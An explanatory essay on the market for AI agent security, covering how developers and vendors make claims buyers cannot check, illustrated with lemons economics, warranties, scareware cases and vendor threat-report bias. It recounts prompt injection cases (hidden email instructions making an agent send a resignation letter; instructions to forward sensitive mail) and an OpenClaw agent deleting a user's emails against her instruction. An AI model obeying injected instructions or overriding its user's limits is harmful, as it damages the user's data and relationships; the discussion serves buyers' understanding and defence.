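# How commercial incentives shape the safety claims made for AI agent products

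## AI agents, the companies that sell them, and the claims they make

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions through tools, with limited human involvement. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The tools are other software that the model can operate, such as a mailbox, web browser, file store or payment system. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers and work through routine office tasks.

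Companies that build AI agents sell more when buyers think agents are safe, while companies that sell security products for agents sell more when buyers think agents are dangerous and that the products work. Both publish a great deal, much of it free, so buyers researching the risks of agents are often reading material from companies that sell agents or security products for them.

### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

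A chatbot asked to deal with an email returns a draft, which a person then edits, sends or discards. An agent with access to the mailbox works in a loop. The model receives the request and picks a tool, such as an inbox search. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the results to the model as text. The model uses them to pick the next step, and the loop continues until the task is done or someone stops it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, lists what agents add to chat: planning, tools, data sources, memory and actions such as sending email or updating records. An agent can therefore send a mistaken email before a person has a chance to correct it.

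An AI agent that can read and send its owner's email receives both the owner's requests and strangers' emails as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on Atlas, the company's web browser with a built-in agent. An email in the user's inbox contained hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on it and sent the resignation letter. No real attacker was involved, as the attack was found by a model OpenAI had trained to look for such weaknesses.

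Excess permissions are a less visible problem. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software weaknesses, gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming mail. The assistant only needs to read mail, but the developer chose a plug-in that can also send it. The permission to send does no harm until an attacker emails the agent instructions to search the mailbox for sensitive information and forward it.

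An agent can also do damage without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the same instruction had worked on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. The agent condensed its earlier conversation to make room, lost the instruction and began deleting emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Small errors also add up over a long task. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, as saying that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, only about 36% of such runs (0.95 to the 20th power) finish without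 a mistake.

A control is any measure that limits, monitors or stops what an agent does. For an email assistant, OWASP recommends a plug-in that can only read messages, a login with read-only rights, or a rule that the owner must press "send" on every draft. OWASP distinguishes these from logging and hourly limits on messages sent, which reduce damage but don't prevent it. The difference matters for sellers' claims because a company can honestly call a log a control while the buyer takes the word to mean prevention.

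An agent incident is an event in which an agent caused or nearly caused harm, through an attack, an error or an action beyond its task. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) lists the deletion of Yue's emails as an incident. The Atlas resignation was a laboratory demonstration, and no one lost a job. Sales material often presents incidents and demonstrations side by side.

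The risks of AI agents are real. In May 2026, six government cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance. TechInformed reported that they warned organisations against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and told them to begin with low-risk tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also offers advice that neither group of sellers has much reason to give. For repetitive work, it suggests that organisations consider eliminating low-value processes, since that may carry less risk than automating them with an agent.

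### Who sells what

An agent developer is a company that builds and sells an AI agent. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known, and large software companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce sell agents inside their office and customer-service products. A security vendor sells products meant to protect organisations from attacks on agents or from agents' own errors. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike are large, established vendors that extended existing product lines, while younger companies such as Zenity and Noma Security focus mainly on securing agents.

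Several companies that sell AI agents now also supply security tools. Microsoft sells agents and the tools that find and govern them. OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, a startup whose software finds security flaws in AI models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) described a plan to build that software into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing corporate agents. Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, whose technology protects sensitive data while AI systems use it, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic (2026) launched a "Cyber Mission" that offers its models, engineers and research to defenders of power grids and water systems. The programme is not an ordinary security business, since part of it, a scanner for open-source software, is free, but it still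 makes Anthropic a supplier of defences against misuse of the kind of model it sells.

### Danger claims, safety claims and protection claims

A danger claim is a statement that agents expose buyers to a risk. Palo Alto Networks' *What's shaping the AI agent security market in 2026* (2026) has a typical one: if companies do not monitor and restrict what agents may do, "organizations can be left exposed to escalation attacks, data breaches" and other incidents. (In an escalation attack, an intruder with limited access gains much more.) The claim is true, but because it uses the word "can", it would still be true if such breaches were very rare.

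A protection claim is a vendor's statement that its product prevents or detects a risk. A month later, in *Securing the Agentic Endpoint* (2026), the same company promised that its purchase of the startup Koi would help give customers "a single control plane to secure enterprise-wide AI adoption", meaning one console for supervising every AI system in the business. The company dropped its earlier hedge and did not explain what "secure" means, including which attacks customers would be protected against and how often, so buyers have to find that out elsewhere.

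A safety claim is a developer's statement that its own agent is safe or secure. In the Atlas post, dated December 22, 2025, OpenAI wrote that its cycle of finding attacks and training against them could end up "materially reducing real-world prompt-injection risk", but it gave no figure for how often attacks still succeed. Safety claims in 2026 were similar. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI presented Frontier as a way to help ensure that each agent has suitable guardrails and data access. Anthropic announced automated monitoring for misuse among its new "Enterprise Frontier Safeguards" while it was still answering for a run of security incidents, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026). These claims describe the companies' safety work and tools, and may well be accurate, but a buyer can't learn from them how safe the agent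 is.

Developers of AI agents sometimes acknowledge the dangers of their products, and security vendors sometimes admit the limits of theirs, though the timing can suit the vendors' commercial interests. OpenAI conceded in the same post that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never go away completely, and it advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need. When the network company F5 announced in December 2026 that it would buy Zenity, its product chief, Kunal Anand, described an attack hidden in a calendar invite ("No click. No human review.") and explained why neither company's product was enough by itself. F5's could block traffic but had no information about what an agent was meant to be doing, while Zenity's could enforce rules only as far as its connections to other platforms allowed. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*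 (Otto, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Anand's account of the two gaps is frank, but it came out on the day F5 announced a purchase meant to fill them.

### How the claims reach buyers

Few of these claims look like advertisements. Many journalists rely heavily on threat reports, which are documents, usually free, in which a company describes attacks or incidents it has observed. In mid-2025 SC Media's *AI's brightest promise may be its biggest risk* drew on Gartner, Cisco Talos, Cobalt, Flashpoint and Kaspersky and ended by citing "multiple independent and recent reports". Apart from Gartner, a research firm, those names all belong to companies that sell security products or services. VentureBeat (2026) likewise credited "multiple independent researchers" for figures on exposed OpenClaw installations that came from Bitsight, SecurityScorecard and Koi Security, all vendors. These companies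 are presumably independent of each other but not of the market they sell to, a distinction that a reader in a hurry will miss.

Cisco found that 85% of the enterprise customers it surveyed were running agent pilots and only 5% had moved agents into production. VentureBeat inferred that the vast majority of the agents lacked proper governance, but this is a guess about the pilots, since neither figure measures governance.

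Incident commentary retells an event, often someone else's, and draws a lesson from it. Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security vendor Zenity, explained OpenAI's resignation email demonstration step by step and called it "the entire risk captured in one simple story". It also reported that OpenAI had fixed the flaw. OpenAI had used the demonstration to show that its defences were improving, while Zenity presented it as a reason to worry about agents.

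When a company writes a buyer's guide, the criteria tend to resemble its own products. After the 2026 RSA Conference, the security industry's annual trade fair, Zenity complained in an essay that most "agentic AI security" on display was old products with a new label. The complaint is plausible, and Gartner had similarly accused developers a year earlier of "agent-washing" ordinary automation scripts. But Zenity's requirements for a serious product included visibility, posture management (checking how agents are set up before they run), and detection and response, all of which it sells. The essay gave particular weight to analysing an agent's intent and called identity, meaning control over which accounts and credentials an agent may use, only one signal among many. Palo Alto Networks, which was selling identity controls, told buyers that identity is the foundation. CrowdStrike's core product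 records what programs do on a computer, and its technology chief told VentureBeat that watching actions is a solvable problem but reading intent is not. All three companies may be sincere, since people build what they believe in, but a buyer who follows their advice will find that their criteria conflict.

Product rankings can also rely on vendors' claims, though they look more independent. Alspach (2026) chose products for *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026* based on their technical advances and "opportunities for channel partners", meaning the resellers who read the magazine. The entries are built around statements from vendors. In one, a chief executive warned of "a ticking time bomb of risk". Research firms such as Gartner, whose clients include both buyers and sellers of technology, publish more formal comparisons and forecasts.

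Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests, risks and limits of a model or agent. A system card usually has far more detail than a sales page, but the developer still decides which results to include.

### A crowded market

"Almost every security vendor today claims to have a solution for AI agent security," wrote Palo Alto Networks, which makes that claim too, in January 2026. At the RSA Conference that year, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks all presented new products for registering or supervising agents. New companies kept entering the market through the autumn. AIR Security appeared in September with $50 million and a "firewall" that inspects the plug-ins agents use (Townsend, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, 2026). Five weeks later, news came that Rein Security had raised $25 million to secure AI agents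 (Wheatley, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*, 2026).

Meanwhile, larger companies were buying smaller ones. SailPoint bought Entro in June for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*). In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), KuppingerCole analyst Jonathan Care listed three more of the year's deals, between Cisco and Astrix, 1Password and Apono, and Check Point and Cyata. Care expected products that only detect prompt injection to be absorbed into larger security systems and developers' own guardrails.

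The Agent Security Index (2026), an online directory, listed 102 tools on November 20, of which 28 had been bought or had a parent company. Four weeks earlier, *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) counted 83. Some of the increase came from adding products that already existed, so it is a poor measure of how fast the market is growing. The October edition also found no public price for 38 of the 62 tools that were not purely open source.

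The market is still small. Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on securing all kinds of AI, including agents, would rise 68.7% in a year to almost $4.8 billion in 2027. That implies about $2.8 billion for 2026. F5's price for Zenity equals a quarter of that amount, which makes sense only if F5 expects the market to grow substantially. Gartner also has a stake in the subject, as its press release ends by promoting its conferences and a paid report on the "$16.4 Billion Opportunity" in securing AI.

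After the RSA Conference, Zenity predicted that customers would move from narrow products to broad platforms within 18 to 24 months, and that vendors who merely relabelled old tools would "get absorbed or left behind". By the first week of December, Zenity had agreed to be acquired.

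## Why sellers can profit from claims that buyers cannot check

A company comparing a hundred tools for securing AI agents has much the same problem as someone buying a used car: the seller knows things about the product that the buyer does not. Economists call this information asymmetry. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how it can drive good products off the market, even when buyers want them and would pay enough to cover their cost. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.)

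### How weak tools can drive out effective ones

Suppose half the security tools on sale are effective and worth 100 to a buyer, and the other half are weak and worth 20. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, 60. If an effective tool costs 70 to make, its maker loses at least 10 on every sale and leaves the market. Once buyers realise that only weak tools remain, they will pay no more than 20. Each lost sale of an effective tool wastes 30, the tool's value to the buyer minus its cost.

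If a share q of the tools is effective, buyers will pay up to 20 + 80q, which covers the cost of 70 only when q is at least 62.5%. A market where most tools work can therefore include some that don't. But every ineffective tool lowers the price of the effective ones, and a maker who improves a tool shares the benefit with every competitor.

Akerlof's own example has a worse outcome. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. At any price p up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average car for sale has quality p/2 and is worth 3p/4 to a buyer. So no one buys at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof counted this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to cheated buyers' losses.

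Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) used the model to explain why bad security products so often beat good ones. Schneier's *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007) gave the example of the Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Reviewers at Tweakers.net found that it erased nothing and that the data on it was not even encrypted. Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, admitted he had no idea whether a competing stick from Kingston was any better, since both companies made the same claims.

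### Why a quiet year proves little

The owner of a security tool may never learn whether it works, whereas a car's owner usually learns before long whether it is a lemon. A year without an incident could mean that the tool worked or that nobody attacked. Suppose attackers seriously target one company in twenty each year. Every customer with a perfect tool would have a quiet year, but so would 95% of customers with a useless one. A buyer who initially thought the tool equally likely to be perfect or useless should be only 51% confident after a quiet year that it is perfect.

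Woods (2023), in *Lemons and Liability*, calls security products credence goods, the economists' term for goods whose quality is hard to judge even after buying them. Some survey evidence suggests that companies do struggle to judge their defences. In a study by the research firm Forrester, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, companies rated their controls about equally effective regardless of how many incidents they had had (discussed on the blog Financial Cryptography, 2010). Some of these ratings may have been right, since companies with valuable information attract more attacks, but the ratings were of little use for telling good controls from bad.

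Testing is hard too. *The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) gives the example of a burglar alarm. The owner can check that it beeps, but testing it against a real break-in would require a competent and honest burglar, who is hard to find. Even if that burglar failed, the next one would look for gaps the first had missed and might succeed. A filter against prompt injection is hard to test for the same reason, since attackers can keep rewording their instructions until something gets through.

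When buyers cannot check a product's security, they judge it by what they can see. Schneier recalls that more than a hundred firewalls competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that the winners were easy to set up and did not annoy users. Magazine reviewers compared how many packets of data each firewall handled per second, because they could measure that.

### What each claim earns

Grigg offers a formula for what a security tool is worth. In a simplified version, the tool saves C × p × s a year on average, where C is the cost of an incident, p is the probability of an incident in a year, and s is the share of incidents the tool stops. The full version also counts tools that make incidents cheaper. If an incident costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of happening in a year, a tool that stops half of incidents saves an average of $50,000 a year. Buyers know none of these numbers well,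 so sellers can gain by changing what buyers believe about them.

A danger claim raises the buyer's estimate of p or C. If buyers come to believe the probability is 10%, the same tool seems worth $100,000, and so does every similar tool on the market. A vendor may need only one demonstration or someone else's incident to make such a claim. Vendors gain most from customers who are worried but adopt agents anyway, because a company that gives up on agents has no use for a tool to secure them.

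Claims of danger are also hard to refute. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) points out that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack may still come later. So no observation can refute the claim that a company needs a particular control to be secure. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that does not refute the advice that such passwords are unsafe. The list of recommended controls keeps growing because new attacks add to it and no observation can show that an old control is unnecessary.

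A vendor could make a claim about danger testable by adding a number and a deadline, for example that one in ten companies without an agent firewall will lose data by the end of 2027, but it has little commercial reason to do so. Loss records could also show that companies with a control fare no better than those without it, which would matter to buyers even if it didn't settle whether the control was necessary. But Hastings (2020) complains in *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* that accurate public data on threats and attacks is scarce.

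Developers want buyers to believe that a serious incident is unlikely. Suppose an agent would save a company $120,000 a year after paying for itself, but the company fears a 10% chance of a $2 million incident. The expected loss is $200,000, so the company does not buy. If the developer persuades it that the probability is 5%, the expected loss falls to $100,000 and the company buys. Safety claims are riskier to make than danger claims because, by Herley's logic, a single successful attack refutes the claim that an agent is secure, so developers have a reason to hedge. For example, OpenAI's hope of "materially reducing" the risk of prompt injection in Atlas is compatible with any number of successful attacks.

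A protection claim raises the buyer's estimate of s only for the vendor's own product. Like a safety claim, it can be refuted by a test, but someone has to run that test. If a proper test costs $80,000 and the tool saves $50,000 a year, a buyer with a one-year contract will not pay for the test. Fifty buyers could share the cost at $1,600 each, but someone would have to organise them, and each would prefer to read the results without paying. A similar complaint appeared in Financial Cryptography in 2010: security buyers had no powerful independent institutions to check what sellers told them.

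Even a good test stops working once sellers know what is in it. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) discusses Volkswagen's diesel engines, which ran cleanly in emissions tests but polluted more on the road. It also proves that, for any finite test, there is an AI model that gets every test question right and every other question wrong. Real products generalise better than this worst case, but it shows why a perfect score on a public list of prompt injections is weak evidence. Buchsbaum and colleagues recommend keeping tests secret or replacing them often, both of which cost money.

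### Why vendors give threat reports away

A threat report is what economists call a public good, because one company can use it without leaving less for others, and the publisher cannot easily limit a public report to people who pay. Markets tend to produce too few public goods. Grigg describes sharing security information as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all companies would be better off if they all shared, but each does better by keeping quiet. Publishing details of an attack helps the victim's competitors and embarrasses the victim.

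Publishing a threat report can benefit a vendor because the report is also an advertisement. It raises the perceived danger and puts the vendor's name next to it. Finding a new attack takes skill, so the report also shows buyers that the company employs capable people. Woods and Moore's *Cyber warranties* lists published research among the ways vendors signal quality. Such research is better evidence of the researchers' ability than of the product's, since a team can be excellent at breaking agents while its employer's filter misses most attacks.

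Vendors would probably not publish many of these reports if they had no advertising value, and defenders would know less. But vendors have more reason to investigate threats that their products address and that paying customers worry about. A study of 700 threat reports found that attacks on civil society groups got little coverage. The reports can therefore mislead readers about which risks are common, even if every incident in them is real.

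### When sellers have reason to be honest

A claim is more believable when it would be expensive for a bad seller to make. The economist Michael Spence, whose work Grigg summarises, developed this idea for education. Employers can learn something about an applicant from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to get. A warranty can work the same way.

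A warranty can help buyers tell apart the tools worth 100 and 20. Suppose that attackers target one customer in ten each year, and that the effective tool stops 90% of attacks and the weak one 18%. Each maker can promise to pay a customer 1,000 after a successful attack. Buyers will pay 100 for any tool with this warranty, but nothing extra for the warranty itself. The warranty costs the maker of the effective tool an average of 10 per customer, which leaves a profit of 20. It would cost the maker of the weak tool 82, more than the 80 gained by passing the tool off as effective, so that maker does not offer one.

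A warranty doesn't help buyers tell the two makers apart if its fine print excludes most claims. If exclusions defeat nine claims in ten, the warranty costs the weak maker only about 8, so both makers offer it. The warranty also fails when the better product is only moderately good. If the effective tool stops half of attacks and the weak one stops a tenth, a payout big enough to deter the weak maker costs the effective maker about 44, which is more than its margin of 30.

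Real warranties have many limits and exclusions. Woods and Moore read 15 for security products and found that ten promised only to repair or replace a defective product. The other five covered some costs of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million. But a back-up provider excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords, and a company that reviewed source code excluded attacks through previously unknown flaws. None covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties. Woods and Moore still saw some value in the warranties, because buyers can learn from the exclusions what the product can't do.

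Woods later found that buyers gave security products with warranties an average of 4.81 stars out of five, against 4.46 for similar products without them. That fits the theory, but as Woods acknowledges, ratings also reflect other things, such as customer service, and only five of the 31 products had a warranty. According to Coalition, an insurer, CrowdStrike's chief executive said in 2022 that the company had not paid a single warranty claim in four years. Coalition took this as proof that such warranties are largely marketing, but CrowdStrike would also have paid no claims if its product had worked perfectly. Coalition also sells the insurance that customers might buy instead.

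Reputation restrains sellers when customers can see failures, trace them to the seller and buy elsewhere. If an exaggerated claim earns 50 now and puts 200 of future sales at risk, it is profitable if the chance of discovery is below 25%. For security tools that chance may well be lower, partly because companies treat incidents as commercially sensitive and do not pool their experience. Future sales matter less to founders who hope to sell their startup within two years, although a bad reputation would lower the price. Large companies have more repeat business to lose, but their reputations can also protect mediocre products. Anderson observed that managers often knowingly buy flawed products from big-name suppliers because doing so makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong.

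A customer can hold a seller liable only if the customer can show that the product caused the loss and the contract allows a claim. Attacks often pass through several systems, and Woods notes that investigators do not reliably identify one root cause. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes describes a likely dispute over agents, in which the customer blames the developer and the developer replies that the customer configured the agent badly or gave it too much access. Contracts often settle in advance who bears the loss. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the think tank CSIS, reports that AI vendors' liability caps shift the remaining risk to the companies that deploy their products.

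Insurers could in principle check claims that individual buyers cannot afford to check, and they have a reason to, since they lose money when they believe a false one. Fire insurers did this by supporting building codes and charging less where communities enforced them. This approach works if insurers have loss data and can verify that the promised controls exist. CSIS says that AI insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether those controls are real. Many have responded by withdrawing coverage, and by April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

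Claims about AI insurance can also serve as marketing. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They warned that their results describe what insurers publicly say they cover, which may differ from what a policy would pay. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from policies that were not designed to cover agents. AIUC sells insurance for agents, so it can profit from warning about this exposure. Rosanes reports that some in the industry made that objection.

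The reliability of a certification depends on who pays the examiner. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays, and Anderson found that vendors shopped around for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government itself evaluated the products it meant to rely on. AIUC both certifies and insures agents, so at least it can lose money if it certifies a bad one.

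Competitors can also expose false claims, since they have the skill to test each other's products and may win customers by doing it. Security vendors regularly attack developers' agents and publish the results, which makes exaggerating safety riskier. Exaggerated claims of danger get less scrutiny, because other vendors benefit from them and buyers will discount a developer's denial. Outsiders such as Tweakers.net are more credible, but Schneier notes that the Secustick was a simple product. By the time someone has properly tested a complicated one, the vendor has released a new version.

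### How well the lemons model fits

Security tools differ from used cars in ways that make them unlikely to be as bad as the model predicts. Many buyers are experts, and they can try a product before paying for it. Leichter (2007), in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, quotes the objection that each used car is different, whereas a vendor sells much the same software to everyone. One good test could therefore serve thousands of customers. But a trial mostly shows whether a tool installs cleanly, slows people down or raises false alarms. Testing it against a determined attacker takes more time and skill, and many buyers told the Debate Security project in 2020 that they lacked these.

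The market is also growing, although Akerlof's model predicts that distrust will shrink it. Claims about danger may partly explain this, since they raise what buyers will pay even for a tool of doubtful quality. Many buyers may also be paying for compliance rather than effectiveness. The Forrester study concluded that compliance drives security budgets more than security does, and a weak tool can satisfy an auditor as well as a strong one.

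Grigg objects that sellers don't know how well their products work either, because they cannot predict what attackers will try. On this account, with both sides guessing, companies end up copying each other's purchases because a victim that bought what everyone else bought gets less of the blame. Grigg seems right about future attacks but is less convincing about what sellers have already measured. A developer that attacks its own agent thousands of times knows how often the agent failed, and a vendor knows how many test attacks its filter missed.

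For those results, developers have a remedy that Akerlof's sellers lacked. The economist David Autor, quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*, argues that good products can drive down the price of bad ones if sellers have a credible way to disclose quality. Suppose three agents are worth 100, 60 and 20, and a cheap, trusted test exists. The developer of the best agent publishes its score. Buyers then value each of the other two at 40, their average worth, so the developer of the middle agent publishes too, and buyers can infer that the remaining agent is the worst. Without a trusted test the argument fails, because each developer can choose a test on which its own agent scores well and publish that score.

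## How security products were sold before AI agents

The phrase "fear, uncertainty and doubt" (FUD) comes from the sale of large office computers. According to *FUD*, an entry in The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, the engineer Gene Amdahl defined it after leaving IBM to found a competing company. He used it to describe what IBM's salespeople instilled in customers who were considering his machines. The salespeople promised good things to customers who stayed with IBM and hinted that other makers' equipment had a bleak future. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping computing's FUD factor at bay*, they also reminded customers that "No one was ever fired for buying IBM." Customers could hardly refute a hint, and a wrong choice was expensive because one maker's computers could not communicate with another's. Once open standards let customers mix machines in the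 1980s, they could buy the fastest.

IBM's salespeople used "fear, uncertainty and doubt" to make customers afraid of buying from someone else. In the 1990s people increasingly used the phrase about Microsoft, and it came to cover any disinformation that a company uses against competitors. In security it usually means exaggerated warnings about attacks, which can also make customers afraid of buying nothing.

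### Scans that always found something

Scareware is software that frightens people into paying for it, usually with a false virus alert. In 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, sued a group that traded as Innovative Marketing and ByteHosting Internet Services. According to the FTC, the group's advertisements on popular websites appeared to scan the visitor's computer, always reported dangerous files, and then offered software to remove them for $40 to $60. The FTC (2011) said the group also claimed to have found illegal pornography. More than a million people bought products such as WinFixer, Drive Cleaner and Antivirus XP.

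Sellers of fake antivirus software can make a lot of money from a small share of the people they reach. *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues, 2011) examined three of these businesses using the contents of their servers, which hosting companies had shut down and handed over. Each business gave away a "trial" program that displayed constant warnings, then charged about $50 to $100 for a licence to remove the supposed infections. Just over 2% of installations led to a sale at each business, but together the three earned more than $130 million, or roughly $1.20 per installation.

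The licence key switched off the false warnings, so a customer who had paid saw the same thing as a customer of a working product. The sellers also gave refunds, and they gave more when more customers disputed the charge with their credit card company. This kept complaints down and let the sellers stay in business longer. The refunds helped to hide the fraud, even though a generous refund policy can be a sign of confidence in a product.

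In 2012 a court ordered the last defendant in the Innovative Marketing case to pay more than $163 million, but victims received only about $6.4 million, which the FTC sent out in some 320,000 refund cheques averaging $20. That money came from settlements with other defendants. Other companies later used the same method. In 2024 two companies in Cyprus, Restoro and Reimage, agreed to pay $26 million over fake Microsoft Windows pop-ups that told people their computers had viruses. According to the FTC (2024), the companies first sold people software for $27 to $58, which buyers had to call a number to "activate". The person who answered then told them they also needed a technician, for hundreds of dollars more.

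The American office-supply chain Office Depot is a more useful comparison for the agent market because it was an established company selling a real repair service. It advertised a free "PC check-up", in which an employee ran a program called PC Health Check while the customer watched. The first screen had questions about whether the computer had frequent pop-ups, slowness, crashes, or warnings of a virus or demands to pay for removing one. The program then appeared to scan the computer and reported symptoms of malicious software. A button led to a description of recommended services, which could cost hundreds of dollars.

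According to the FTC, ticking any one of the four boxes produced the malware result, regardless of the scan or the state of the computer. The alleged deception was presenting the customer's own answer as a finding of the scan. The questions themselves had some basis, since a slow computer may have a virus. But someone who had been seeing scareware pop-ups would have honestly ticked the box about virus warnings, and Office Depot would then have tried to sell them a repair.

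Employees noticed the problem, and in 2012 one wrote to managers at OfficeMax, which merged with Office Depot the following year, "I cannot justify lying to a customer". Office Depot nevertheless told its shops to keep running the program and to turn at least half of all runs into sales. It paid managers and staff extra commission for meeting weekly targets. The company stopped only in late 2016, after a Seattle television station reported that its shops were claiming to find malware on brand-new computers.

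In 2019 Office Depot agreed to pay $25 million, and Support.com, which supplied the program and carried out the repairs, agreed to pay $10 million. The FTC said Support.com had received tens of millions of dollars from Office Depot. The settlement let both companies deny wrongdoing, the Miami Herald reported, and 541,247 customers got cheques averaging $63.35. Those customers did much better than Innovative Marketing's, probably because Office Depot was a large company with money a regulator could reach.

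### Which attacks vendors write about

Companies that sell genuine security products have less need to invent attacks, because there are plenty of real ones, but they choose which to describe. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) expected vendors to favour attacks that used a new technique, hit a prominent victim or came from a notorious attacker, because reports on such attacks impress the wealthiest customers. They based these criteria on public statements, earlier research and an interview with a researcher at a prominent vendor. Vendors using these criteria would tend to overlook attacks on civil society groups, such as charities and activist networks. These groups have little to spend on security, and attackers can often get into their systems with cheap, familiar methods.

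The researchers collected all the public reports they could find on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Vendors published 629 of the 700 reports, and independent research centres published the other 71. For each report, the researchers recorded whether it discussed an attack on civil society and, if so, whether as the main subject, a secondary subject or a passing mention. They also recorded where the victims were, which government, if any, the report named as responsible, and whether the attackers used commercial spyware, which is surveillance software that companies sell to governments.

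Only 82 of the 629 vendor reports (13%) discussed an attack on civil society. Such attacks were the main subject of 22 reports and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 mentioned them in passing. Eight vendor reports followed the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. Over the same period, Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, tracked the spread of commercial spyware systems from 12 countries in 2012 to 51 in 2018.

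The vendors also concentrated on certain attackers and places. When they linked an attack on civil society to a country, it was China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres linked six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to others, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Vendors reported attacks on civil society in only one African country, Egypt, and in no South American country. The independent centres found victims in five African countries and in Ecuador, Brazil and Paraguay.

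These counts alone can't show that 13% is too low, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The study's better evidence concerns APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. In one of the group's campaigns to steal email passwords, Citizen Lab found that 21% of the targets belonged to civil society, second to governments at 24%. SecureWorks, a vendor, put the share at 36% in a similar campaign. Yet only 15 of the vendors' 57 reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority.

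Vendors also published little about two campaigns against Tibetan activists. Citizen Lab estimated that one campaign had cost its operators only about $1,000, and no vendor reported on it. Recorded Future, a vendor, reported on the same attacker six months after Citizen Lab did, but by then the attacker's methods had become more sophisticated. A group called Tropic Trooper ran the other campaign. Vendors published five reports on this group, all about attacks on governments and companies. One of them, by Trend Micro, listed a web domain with "tibetnews" in its name among the technical clues but did not discuss what it implied.

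The study is good evidence that vendors select their topics, but not that their reports are false. Maschmeyer and colleagues describe the fault as one of "omission rather than commission". They cite other research on exaggeration in threat reports, but did not check whether the 629 reports were accurate.

They also acknowledge that their data cannot show why vendors left civil society out. Vendors presumably have the clearest view of their customers' networks, so they may never have noticed many attacks on activists. That bias would be unintentional, but it would still have a commercial cause. The APT28 reports and the Tibetan domain suggest that ignorance is at most part of the explanation. The independent centres are biased too, since they look specifically for attacks on civil society. Deibert directs one of them, Citizen Lab.

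Maschmeyer and colleagues think that because of these omissions, Russia's use of stolen emails and disinformation in the 2016 US election surprised scholars and officials, who had relied on vendors' reports that mostly covered espionage and sabotage. This is plausible, but the reports had not left out disinformation completely. In 2014, the vendor FireEye warned in the first commercial report on APT28 that the group was targeting journalists, partly to spread disinformation.

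### What vendors' research has achieved

Vendors' publications have also corrected exaggerated fears. In 2010 vendors supplied most of the public evidence about Stuxnet, the first malicious program known to have caused physical damage. Many people at the time thought that a handful of hackers could cripple a country. In 2013 Lindsay, one of the three researchers, drew mainly on commercial reports to argue that an attack like Stuxnet was generally beyond lone hackers, small groups and even organised criminals. Volunteers have since collected vendors' reports in shared archives, which help defenders who cannot afford a subscription. Vendors borrowed the idea of publishing such investigations from Citizen Lab, which exposed a Chinese espionage campaign across 103 countries in 2009.

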